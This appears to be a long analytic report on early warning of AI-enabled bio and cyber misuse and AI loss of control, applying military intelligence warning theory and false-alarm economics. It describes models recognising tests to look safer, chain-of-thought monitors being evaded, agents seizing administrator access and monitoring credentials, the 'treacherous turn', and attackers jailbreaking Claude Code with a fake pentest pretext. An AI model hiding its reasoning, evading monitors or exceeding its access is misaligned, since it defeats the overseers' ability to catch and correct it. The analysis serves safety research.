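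Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Participants received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no training in the laboratory techniques. The tasks modelled how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as the product. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

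The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

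Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. They later calculated that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is therefore weak evidence for or against a modest benefit from AI.

Other measures suggest some benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and those who succeeded with AI did so about six days sooner on average. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. However, the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

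The participants' records help explain why the benefit was small. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials for the cloning task, and beginners may not have known enough to spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial gives some reassurance about average beginners using mid-2025 models, but much less about newer models, better tools or skilled users. Hong and colleagues say it may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Even without AI, lack of skill was not a complete barrier, since five people finished the core tasks using only the internet.

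The trial also supplied the laboratory and the materials, so it could not show whether AI helps people obtain them. Suppliers and regulators may notice an outsider who has to obtain them. If AI makes the skills easier to acquire, warning will depend more on noticing people at this stage.

### Cyber ability in simulated networks

Cyberattacks require no laboratory, and AI models can already carry out many of the steps on their own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete without help. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. This raises the implied annual growth from a factor of about 2.8 to nearly 6.

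Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. It also describes the task set as narrow, so the doubling time is better evidence that ability is rising quickly than of how soon a particular attack will become possible.

AISI also tests models in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model that already has initial access must carry out a long series of steps. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the results for two ranges. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10, though with so few attempts, chance could explain the difference. Mythos Preview also completed a 7-step attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts.

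The pace of change is clearer than the ranking. In Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, AISI says that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner tasks. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step attack.

These results are evidence of capability but not of intent to attack. They also leave out how an attacker first gets into the network, and a real company may have staff who notice an intruder. But greater reliability could itself reduce the warning that defenders receive, because each failed attempt is a chance for them to notice the attacker. If attempts are independent, an attacker who succeeds 30% of the time fails an average of 2.3 times before the first success. At 60%, the average falls to 0.7.

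### What developers have detected

AI companies can see some misuse directly because customers send their requests to the companies' own computers. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. In November the company reported that the group had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

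The operators divided the work into tasks that looked harmless and told the model it was helping a legitimate company test its defences. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each campaign. The model sometimes invented login details or exaggerated what it had found, so the operators had to check its results.

By the time Anthropic detected the campaign, the group was already attacking its targets, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic investigated for ten days, closed accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The notifications came too late to prevent harm to the organisations already breached, but may have come in time for the others. The public account gave everyone else strategic warning that such campaigns were possible, but no technical signatures that defenders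 could search for on their own networks.

The evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic, whose records outsiders cannot inspect. The company had good access to the facts, but it also had an interest in showing that its monitoring worked.

Earlier developer reports show a similar pattern. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In October, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 and that attackers were mostly using AI to speed up familiar methods. These reports are useful for learning how attackers work, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many there are because, like Dahl's collection of foiled plots, they contain only the cases that someone caught.

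### Attackers who run open models

An attacker can avoid a developer's monitoring by using an open model, one whose developer publishes the files needed to run it. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model privately, so the developer sees no requests, has no account to close and cannot detect work done at an inhuman pace. Users can also remove many of the model's built-in safeguards.

This makes a lack of detections by developers less reassuring. Suppose they would detect 80% of serious campaigns on their own services and never raise a false alarm. If every attacker used those services, a period without a detection would have a likelihood ratio of 0.2 for the hypothesis that a campaign was under way. If half of the attackers used open models privately, the developers would detect only 40% of all campaigns, and the ratio would rise to 0.6, which is only weak evidence that there was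 no campaign.

Careful attackers have the most reason to make this switch, so developers may increasingly see only the careless ones. The best closed models still attract attackers because they are more capable, which may be why GTG-1002 used an American company's service despite the risk of detection. AISI put the gap between open and closed models at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the gap were still that size, the abilities that Mythos Preview showed in spring 2026 would appear in open models between about autumn 2026 and early 2027. Tests of closed models can therefore give some warning of what attackers will soon be able to do in private, as long as the gap remains.

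Attacks that use an open model can still be detected. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malicious software that sent requests to an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model ran on Hugging Face's service, so the requests crossed the internet and left a trace. The team found the software after the attackers sent deceptive emails to government officials. Even if the attackers had run the model on their own machines, investigators could still have found the emails and the software.

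Some signs of misuse can be detected without seeing the attacker's conversations with a model. Downloading a popular model is nearly worthless as an indicator because so many people do it for ordinary reasons. Renting a large amount of computing power is rarer but also usually innocent. Attackers may still talk to informants, move money, or probe a target before they break in. In biology, suppliers can check orders for genetic material whether or not the buyer has used AI.

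Cyberattacks leave traces mostly on the target's own network, and these may appear only shortly before the damage. An attacker can also rehearse on a private copy of common software without touching the target. A company that monitors its own systems might still catch the first attempt to get in, which it would miss if it relied on AI developers to warn it.

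## Whether AI indicators can give warning in time

An indicator helps only if someone recognises it while people can still act. There are four main reasons to doubt that AI indicators will give warning in time: a system may hide the signs, people may lose control too quickly, tests may stop working as systems improve, and there has been no AI catastrophe to check the signs against. A separate dispute, which began in 2017, is about whether people would react even to good evidence.

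### Concealment

The argument from concealment has three premises:

1. A system with aims that its makers did not intend has a reason to hide them, because people would correct it or shut it down if they knew.
2. A capable system can recognise a test and keep incriminating reasoning out of the text that people read.
3. Most AI indicators depend on how a system behaves in tests or on what it writes.

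If all three premises are true, the most dangerous systems may produce the most reassuring results. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* points out that a system that expects a grade may hide a shortcut just to protect its score, so the first premise does not require malice.

Deception worried Grabo more than almost any other part of the warning problem. She thought it could make the most experienced analyst as vulnerable as a novice. Her main source was Barton Whaley, a historian of military deception, who found that the deceiver nearly always succeeded, even against opponents who were skilled deceivers themselves. The same few familiar tricks kept working, and the victim almost never learned of the plan in advance. Before Pearl Harbor, the Japanese navy issued a written war plan with accurate details of its attacks on the Philippines and South-East Asia, but it gave the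 orders for Hawaii only by word of mouth. A spy who stole the plan would have been misled by a genuine document. Whaley may have overestimated how often deception succeeds, since a deception that failed early could leave little for historians to find.

The AI counterpart is evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported tests of several models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, for covert behaviour such as withholding information from users. Training against this behaviour cut its rate in o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the experiments gave causal evidence that this awareness affected behaviour. Models behaved covertly less often when they recognised a test than when they did not, so part of the improvement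 may exist only in tests. In one experimental training run, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

A model that recognises tests could make its measured rate of misbehaviour too low. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it does not suspect a test, and in 1% when it does. If it recognises 2% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, they will measure 8.1%, still close to the true 10%. If it recognises 90%, they will measure 1.9% and may conclude that the problem is nearly solved, although the model's behaviour outside tests has not changed. The rise to 20.6% therefore matters mainly as a sign of where training may lead.

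Researchers knew about this awareness because the models wrote it down. Many current models produce a chain of thought, a written record of intermediate reasoning, and developers use monitors to search it for signs of misconduct. This monitoring has become less reliable. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. This means that the chain of thought contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves, according to OpenAI's definition quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. OpenAI tested Astra under ordinary conditions and under adversarial ones, in which it gave the model a reason to evade the monitor.

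OpenAI's *Safety overview* concedes that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but notes that most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade. The company found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, so evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security restrictions. That last finding is reassuring only to the extent that the tests judged Astra by its actions, because a model whose reasoning reveals less will appear to break fewer rules if testers rely on that reasoning to catch violations.

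The limit to easy tasks may not last either. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's No-CoT Time Horizon* found that Astra, without writing out its reasoning, scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. A model that can do more this way leaves a monitor less to read. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times before writing anything. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard.

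The best reply is to dispute the third premise. Grabo believed that a country could hide its purpose but not its preparations for a great military operation, and she advised analysts to "keep your eyes on the hardware". The nearest equivalents for AI are computing use and network traffic, because they do not depend on a system's account of itself. To these, Bollinger and colleagues add unusual bills and purchases of computing power, and public records of internet addresses and security certificates. A mismatch between words and actions can also be a sign. Grabo told analysts to beware when an adversary spoke softly while building up its forces, and a developer could likewise compare an agent's account of its work with the logs.

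This works only if the agent cannot alter the logs. According to *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters some days after the attack on Hugging Face, and obtained the credentials for the security tool that was supposed to be monitoring it. A developer therefore needs to keep its logs on a system that the agents cannot reach.

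Another problem is cover, Grabo's term for an innocent explanation of activity that cannot be hidden. Armies, for example, say they are on manoeuvres. An agent that a company has assigned to train other models already has excellent cover, because everyone expects it to use a lot of computing power. Hardware signs are therefore much better at revealing a system that has to leave its developer's computers than one that does harm within its assigned work.

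### Sudden change

Warning requires a period in which the signs are visible and people can still respond, which is what the lead-time condition expresses. The second argument is that loss of control might not include such a period. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who wrote IST's list of indicators, acknowledge three limitations that separate this risk from traditional threats:

- Unknown unknowns dominate. Future abilities may lead to loss of control by routes that nobody has foreseen, and so through signs that nobody has listed.
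- The timing is difficult. By the time incidents are widespread and have caused measurable harm, the systems may already be in use at scale.
- AI systems act faster than people can respond, so the interval between detection and intervention may be too short for containment.

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* says that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

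These limitations make warning harder, but they do not show that there would be no early signs. A stronger argument for abrupt loss of control assumes a system that can plan and wait. If it expects people to stop a premature attempt to take control, it will behave well until it could succeed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Before the turn, a safe system and a patient unsafe one are equally likely to behave well, so good behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even years of it provide no evidence about which kind of system it is. In 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a related scenario in which influence-seeking systems eventually cause a sudden and unrecoverable breakdown.

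Capabilities could also change abruptly. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design still better machines, which would make progress much faster. Suppose a developer tests for a dangerous ability every six months. An ability that doubles every four months grows about 2.8-fold between tests, but if it begins to double every month, it grows 64-fold. A model could then go from harmless to dangerous without a test in between.

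The case for gradual emergence is that control has many parts, and people are unlikely to lose all of them at once. Experts convened by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) thought that systems might slowly accumulate influence over social, economic and other decisions. Christiano also described people gradually becoming unable to compete with systems that manipulate and deceive them. IST's *Q&A* about the report borrows the phrase "Gradually, and then suddenly" from Hemingway's description of bankruptcy.

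That description fits the events of summer 2026 fairly well. The New Indian Express dates the first phase to a training run before the attack on Hugging Face. During that run, agents gained internet access within two weeks and administrator access within six, and the company noticed them only when they crashed a server. The July intrusion took only days, but it followed weeks of signs that better monitoring could have found. Grabo found the same pattern in war, where the visible preparations come early and the last steps are quick.

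Speed is also less of a problem when the response is automatic. A developer can program its systems to cut off any agent that contacts an unauthorised address, so that deciding and responding take almost no time. These systems will sometimes cut off harmless agents.

However, a slow loss of control may be no easier to stop than a fast one. Bollinger and colleagues found that people check an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. There may be years to act, but fewer people may still be checking as time passes. A gradual loss of control is also only the likely case, and a system that waits before acting remains possible.

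### Tests that reach their limit

Once a model can answer a test's hardest question, the test can't measure further gains in capability. The third argument is that AI systems are reaching this point faster than people can write new tests, so analysts will be unable to measure capability just as it becomes most dangerous.

The clearest example is the time horizon published by METR, which measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. A review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describes the procedure. METR gave people a set of tasks and paid them extra for speed or success. It defined the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. It then gave the same tasks to AI models and estimated how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A curve of this kind has the form

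P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the length of the task for a person, *b* is how steeply success declines, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. A horizon of two hours therefore means that the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean that the model can be left alone for two hours.

By this measure, the horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025. In May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. METR published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not regard them as robust. It appears to have published none for GPT-6 Astra by early October,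 and it says it may measure some models late or skip them because its capacity is limited.

The formula shows why the readings fail. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and *b* is 1. A model with a 48-hour horizon would pass 75% of them, and one with a 144-hour horizon would pass 90%. On ten such tasks, the expected scores would be 7.5 and 9. Luck could easily produce or hide that difference, even though one horizon is three times the other.

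The estimates also depend on which tasks METR uses. When it enlarged the set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A 55% revision is large, but it equals only about 83 days of progress at the new rate. An error of that size matters little for a rough picture of capabilities, but it matters much more if a company has promised to act when the estimate reaches a particular number.

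The test of Astra without written reasoning has a similar problem. Astra scored near 100% on so many benchmarks that the test's usual curve no longer fitted well, so the researchers added ten imaginary longer benchmarks to get a rough estimate.

One response is to write harder tests, but this is slow. If METR wanted three people to attempt each of 50 tasks that take 40 hours, it would need 6,000 hours of skilled work, or about three person-years. The time available for testing may also be shrinking. The New Indian Express says the UK AI Security Institute's time to test models before release has reportedly fallen from five weeks to five days.

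A test that has reached its limit can still show that a model has crossed a threshold. If a government had decided to require stronger safeguards at a horizon of eight hours, a result of "at least 16 hours" would be enough to trigger them. But the test can no longer help forecast when models will cross the next threshold or tell two very capable models apart.

Incident data have no upper limit of this kind. Every deployment adds to them, and they show what systems do outside tests. There may be many incidents to sort through, though. Homeland Security News Wire's *The 'War Games' Problem* (2026) cites an Axios report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving their agents. Incident data also become available only after someone deploys a system, so when they replace a failed test, the information comes later.

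### No past catastrophe

To calculate a likelihood ratio, an analyst needs to know how often a sign appears before a catastrophe, and nobody has been able to measure this for AI. The fourth argument is that any weight an analyst gives to a sign is therefore a guess. Huang and colleagues accept that loss of control can be fully observed only after it happens, so they tested their score in simulations.

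Whether loss of control of AI has already occurred depends on the definition. Under the broader definitions that Apollo Research reviewed, there are many past cases, but none was a catastrophe.

Military analysts also built their warning methods without an example of the event they were trying to detect. The Soviet attack on the West never came, so they learned from smaller events such as the Soviet invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia. But the same army carried out those invasions, and analysts could see which preparations had led to them. The AI incidents of 2026 are more like crises that subsided without an invasion.

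Near misses can still provide some of the missing information. They show how long detection took and which safeguards failed, and they disprove claims that something cannot happen. They also help estimate the second half of the likelihood ratio, which is how often a sign appears when no catastrophe is coming. A sign that appears in hundreds of incidents without a catastrophe is common under those conditions.

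Past incidents provide limited evidence about how often an incident would turn into a catastrophe. If *n* independent incidents of the same kind have all ended without one, the 95% upper limit on the probability per incident is roughly 3/*n*, or 1% after 300 incidents. A 1% risk might be acceptable for ordinary accidents, but over another 300 incidents it would make at least one catastrophe about 95% likely. The same data could also arise if the true probability were close to zero. In practice the limit is even less informative, because the incidents are not independent and the next ones will involve more capable systems.

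People also disagree about what the near misses were. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* argues that the OpenAI and Anthropic agents pursued the objectives they were given, and that the environments built to contain them were less reliable than expected. Homeland Security News Wire similarly describes software that will try every option unless someone specifies its limits. War on the Rocks also warns against reading human motives into the agents, but finds their coordination troubling. Some agents set hidden tripwires to observe a supposed grader, knowing that this might end their own runs. Others refused to join what one called "clearly infrastructure hacking".

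Both accounts could be partly right, since a badly built enclosure and a system inclined to exploit it can both contribute. If poor containment was the main cause, better enclosures should make such incidents rarer even as models improve. If the training is at fault, similar behaviour should keep appearing in settings where nobody thought to build an enclosure. The incidents of the next year or two could therefore be more informative than those of 2026, provided that companies report them in enough detail to distinguish the two causes.

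### Evidence or permission to react

People sometimes fail to act on evidence in front of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) on this problem. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Yudkowsky began with a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

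Yudkowsky concluded that the main function of a fire alarm is social. Smoke may be better evidence of a fire, but when an alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. He argued that no equivalent signal would show everyone, before it was too late, that it had become acceptable to treat AGI as imminent.

Yudkowsky also argued that we cannot rely on experts to foresee a breakthrough, even one they are about to make. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. These examples show that such errors happen but not how often, because Yudkowsky chose them for being errors. Other experts have expected breakthroughs far sooner than they came.

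Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She doubted that fear of embarrassment explains as much as he supposed, or that groups usually need an alarm before they act. People respond to many dangers as evidence accumulates and they argue about it. She thought it more useful to look for things that help groups respond than to dwell on the absence of a single alarm.

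The smoke experiment does not settle whether students stayed because they were embarrassed to leave or because seeing two calm people gave them some evidence that the smoke was harmless. Those who stayed said afterwards that they had taken it for something like steam or vapour from the air conditioning. This supports the second explanation, though people may not admit to embarrassment or even notice it.

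When evidence is missing, the remedy is better collection. But a list of indicators can help even when it adds no evidence, if people are holding back because they don't feel permitted to act. People who have agreed in advance that a certain sign calls for action do not have to be the first to look alarmed.

By autumn 2026 respected people could now voice alarm in large numbers, at least inside the industry. The New Indian Express reports that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for some mechanism to slow the companies down, and that several company leaders had called for "pacing the frontier". This counts against the strongest version of Yudkowsky's claim. He could fairly answer that they voiced alarm without agreeing that the danger was imminent, and that OpenAI's two-week training pause was a small response. But the people who dismissed the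 alarm mostly did so by explaining the incidents differently. They disagreed about the evidence, which is closer to Grace's view of how groups come to act.

### Which kinds of loss of control leave signs

The four arguments apply with very different force to different kinds of loss of control. The table gives a judgement for five of them.

| Kind of loss of control | Signs that are hard to avoid | Prospect of warning in time |
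|---|---|---|
| A system escapes and needs computing power elsewhere | Network traffic, payments, unexplained computing use | Fairly good, if someone reads logs that the system cannot alter |
| A malfunction in a system with wide authority | Smaller failures of the same kind | Possible in general terms, but probably not for the particular event |
| People gradually hand over decisions | Fewer checks, fewer rejected outputs, loss of the skills to do the work without AI | Plenty of time, but no obvious moment for an alarm |
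| A system secretly sabotages its assigned work | Faults in the work itself | Poor, unless people check the work independently |
| A patient system acts only once it can succeed | Growing capability | Possibly none that reveals its aims |

The first case is closest to the problem Grabo studied, because the system has to obtain things it does not already have. Concealment is most damaging in the last two, where a system can use the access people have given it and needs no visible preparation. Analysts might know only that a patient system had become capable of causing a catastrophe, and they could not tell from its good conduct whether it would cause one.

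In those cases, precautions must be in place before any sign of intent appears. Grabo wrote that the best defence against deception may be to have one's own forces ready, and that routinely dispersing the fleet at Pearl Harbor would have saved it even if every judgement about Japan had been wrong. A developer can similarly restrict what its agents can access and have people check important work independently, before there is any reason to distrust a particular model.

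## False alarms and the cry-wolf problem

A developer that halts an AI system on weak evidence will sometimes halt a harmless one, but waiting for strong evidence will sometimes mean acting too late. Military analysts and weather forecasters face the same tradeoff. Better evidence reduces both errors, but with evidence of a given quality, reducing misses increases false alarms.

### Misses and false alarms

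A warning system can produce a hit, a miss, a false alarm, or a correct silence. The forum post *When should the fire alarm go off* illustrates the trade-off between misses and false alarms with a building's sprinklers, which have to come on in a fire but not whenever there is dust in the air.

When the event is rare, even a good system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that an event occurs in 1% of periods, that analysts detect 80% of these events, and that they also raise an alarm in 5% of the periods when nothing is coming. In 1,000 periods there are 10 events, and the analysts detect 8. They also raise about 50 false alarms in the other 990 periods. Only about 14% of their alarms are right. (Bayes' rule gives the same answer, because an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 16 and moves the odds from 1:99 to 16:99.)

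The share of quiet periods that bring an alarm (5%) is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are wrong (86%). Weather forecasters call the second figure the false-alarm ratio, which is about 75% for American tornado warnings.

Analysts can change the mix of false alarms and missed threats by requiring more or less evidence before they raise an alarm. The table compares the example above with two other invented settings.

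| Evidence demanded | Events detected | Quiet periods with an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 1% | 5 | 10 | 5 | 34% |
| Moderate | 80% | 5% | 8 | 50 | 2 | 14% |
| Weak | 95% | 20% | 9.5 | 198 | 0.5 | 5% |

The analysts look most reliable when they demand strong evidence, but they then miss half the events. The best threshold for evidence depends on how much harm false alarms and missed events each cause.

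### The cost-loss rule

Let *C* be the cost of protecting against an event, *L* the loss that protection would prevent, and *p* the probability of the event. Someone who protects pays *C* whatever happens. Someone who does not protect loses *L* with probability *p*, an expected loss of *pL*. Protection is therefore worthwhile when *pL* > *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*

Roulston and Smith (2004) apply the rule to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. They suppose that six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to help, and that a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each. The ratio of cost to loss is $60/$600, so the boy should raise the alarm whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. His alarms would still be good advice even if up to 90% of them were false.

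If *C* is 1 and *L* is 50, the threshold is 2%. At exactly that probability, 49 out of 50 alarms are false even under a sound policy. With these values, analysts do best if they demand moderate evidence before raising an alarm. Their alarms and misses then cost about 158 per 1,000 periods, compared with 265 if they demand strong evidence, 233 if they accept weak evidence, and 500 if every alarm is ignored.

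Under this rule, the analysts in this example also should not accept weak evidence. Doing so adds about 150 alarms, of which only 1.5 are right. That is 1%, which is below the 2% threshold.

*L* counts only the loss that protection prevents. If a response stops half the damage, the threshold doubles.

Grabo reached a similar conclusion without the formula. In her 1987 monograph, she wrote that a judgement in early December 1941 that Japan had even a 10% chance of attacking Pearl Harbor would probably have led the Navy to disperse the fleet. She thought some dangers were disastrous enough to call for action even at a low probability. Her example was tenuous evidence that terrorists had a nuclear weapon and were preparing to explode it in an American city.

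### Enormous losses and lost credibility

If *L* is large enough, the rule seems to require permanent alarm. In the example above, protecting in every period costs 1,000, which is cheaper than waiting for even weak evidence once *L* exceeds about 1,600. For human extinction, Stix and colleagues used a notional loss of $550 trillion. At that figure, a $1 billion measure that prevented extinction would be worthwhile if the probability of extinction were above 1 in 550,000, and nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe that precisely.

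Precautions that take little effort can stay in place all the time, so they do not need an alarm to trigger them. People wear seat belts on every journey without waiting for signs of a crash, and a developer can always keep its logs out of its agents' reach.

Drastic measures are different because they may themselves be dangerous. Grabo pointed out that a large mobilisation may deter an attack but may also provoke one. If the response adds a probability *r* of the same catastrophe, the threshold becomes *r* + *C*/*L*, which stays above *r* however large *L* is. Opponents of an AI pause make a similar argument when they say that a careful developer that stops may leave a careless one in the lead.

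False alarms may also make people less likely to respond to later warnings. Suppose that each one does future damage worth *K* in this way. The expected cost of a warning is then *C* + (1 − *p*)*K*, and the warning is worthwhile when

*p* > (*C* + *K*)/(*L* + *K*)

With *C* = 1, *L* = 50 and *K* = 5, the threshold rises from 2% to about 11%.

*K* is also likely to grow with *L*, because the later warning may concern the same catastrophe. Suppose a false alarm lowers the chance of a response to the next warning by 10 percentage points, and the next warning has a 20% chance of being true. *K* is then 2% of *L*, so the threshold cannot fall below about 2%, however large *L* becomes. Someone who believes that extinction is at stake therefore still has a reason not to raise the alarm at every slight sign. Grabo thought analysts who always presented the worst case would lose all credibility.

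Roulston and Smith worked out a fuller version of the basic rule for weather forecasts. They assumed that people become more willing to respond as forecasters become more selective. In their simplest model, the share of people who respond equals the probability threshold for issuing a warning, and forecasts of every probability are equally common. If protection costs very little compared with the loss it prevents, the best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%. The UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for early warnings of severe weather, which would look far too high under the basic rule.

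The result depends heavily on the assumptions, and Roulston and Smith acknowledge that the relationship between false alarms and response is poorly understood. In a more flexible version of their model with a cost-loss ratio of 1%, a threshold of about 30% cut average costs by more than half when high-probability forecasts were common and people were fairly tolerant of false alarms. But when such forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant, raising the threshold saved less than 5%, because few forecasts were certain enough for anyone to heed.

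Warnings of AI catastrophe probably resemble this last case, so waiting for near-certainty would help little. Roulston and Smith recommend that forecasters state the probability and let the people who have to act set the threshold.

### Timing and the cry-wolf syndrome

Some warnings look false because the attack comes later than expected. Grabo called the resulting loss of trust the "cry-wolf syndrome", and saw that good intelligence could make it worse. Better collection and analysis lead to an earlier first warning, so people have to wait longer for anything to happen. An army's main combat units may also be in place well before their supplies, so analysts who watch the units expect the attack too soon.

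Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe in 1939 and 1940, often at the last minute. The deputy to Admiral Canaris, Germany's intelligence chief, gave some of the dates to the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. According to Grabo, the warnings were valid when issued, but people stopped believing them after several dates had passed without an attack. The French and Dutch failed to alert their forces for the attack of 10 May 1940.

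Grabo thought analysts should not hold back a warning just because the enemy might change the date. She wanted officials to understand that delay is normal and to stay vigilant. This is sound advice, but following it is expensive when vigilance means keeping reservists away from their jobs.

### The Yom Kippur War

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973, to regain land that Israel had captured in 1967. Israeli military intelligence had believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had bombers or missiles that could threaten Israel's air bases and cities, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this belief "the Concept".

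In the spring of 1973 several sources reported that an attack was planned for May. One was Ashraf Marwan, an aide to President Sadat who was secretly working for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. Defence Minister Moshe Dayan and the chief of staff, David Elazar, took the reports more seriously, and the army began an alert known as Blue-White. The army did not fully mobilise, but the alert lasted until August. Estimates of its cost usually start at about $10 million.

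No attack came, but it is unclear whether the warning was wrong. Sadat wrote in his memoirs that he never meant to attack in May and staged the preparations to mislead Israel. In other accounts, he postponed a real attack, perhaps because Syria was not ready or because the American and Soviet leaders were about to meet. The alert may also have discouraged him. Israeli leaders knew only that Zeira had predicted no war and that there had been none.

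In the autumn the signs returned.

| Date in 1973 | Event | Israeli reading |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Israeli fighters shot down about a dozen Syrian aircraft | The Syrian build-up that followed looked defensive |
| 25 September | King Hussein of Jordan secretly told Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syrian forces were in position to attack | Intelligence doubted that Syria would attack alone |
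| 1 October | Egypt began a large exercise near the Suez Canal | Intelligence accepted that it was an exercise, and a junior officer's memorandum to the contrary did not reach its leaders |
| 4–5 October | The Soviet Union flew its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria | Zeira still rated war unlikely; the regular army went on its highest alert without a general call-up of reservists |
| 6 October, before dawn | Marwan's warning of war that day, near sunset, reached Israel | Meir approved a large mobilisation but refused a pre-emptive air strike |
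| 6 October, about 2 p.m. | Egypt and Syria attacked | |

Israel relied on reservists for most of its army and had counted on at least 48 hours to assemble them, but it got about ten. Fewer than 500 soldiers held the forts along the canal, and on the Golan Heights about 180 Israeli tanks faced some 1,400 Syrian ones. Israel recovered and was advancing on both fronts when the fighting stopped later that month, but it had lost more than 2,600 soldiers.

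The spring alert probably contributed to the later warning failure, because it strengthened Zeira's authority and made another costly alert harder to justify. According to Sadat, Dayan said after the war that he had mobilised twice for nothing, at a cost of $10 million each time, and had not believed the third threat. Sadat is not a neutral witness, and he liked to present the result as his own plan.

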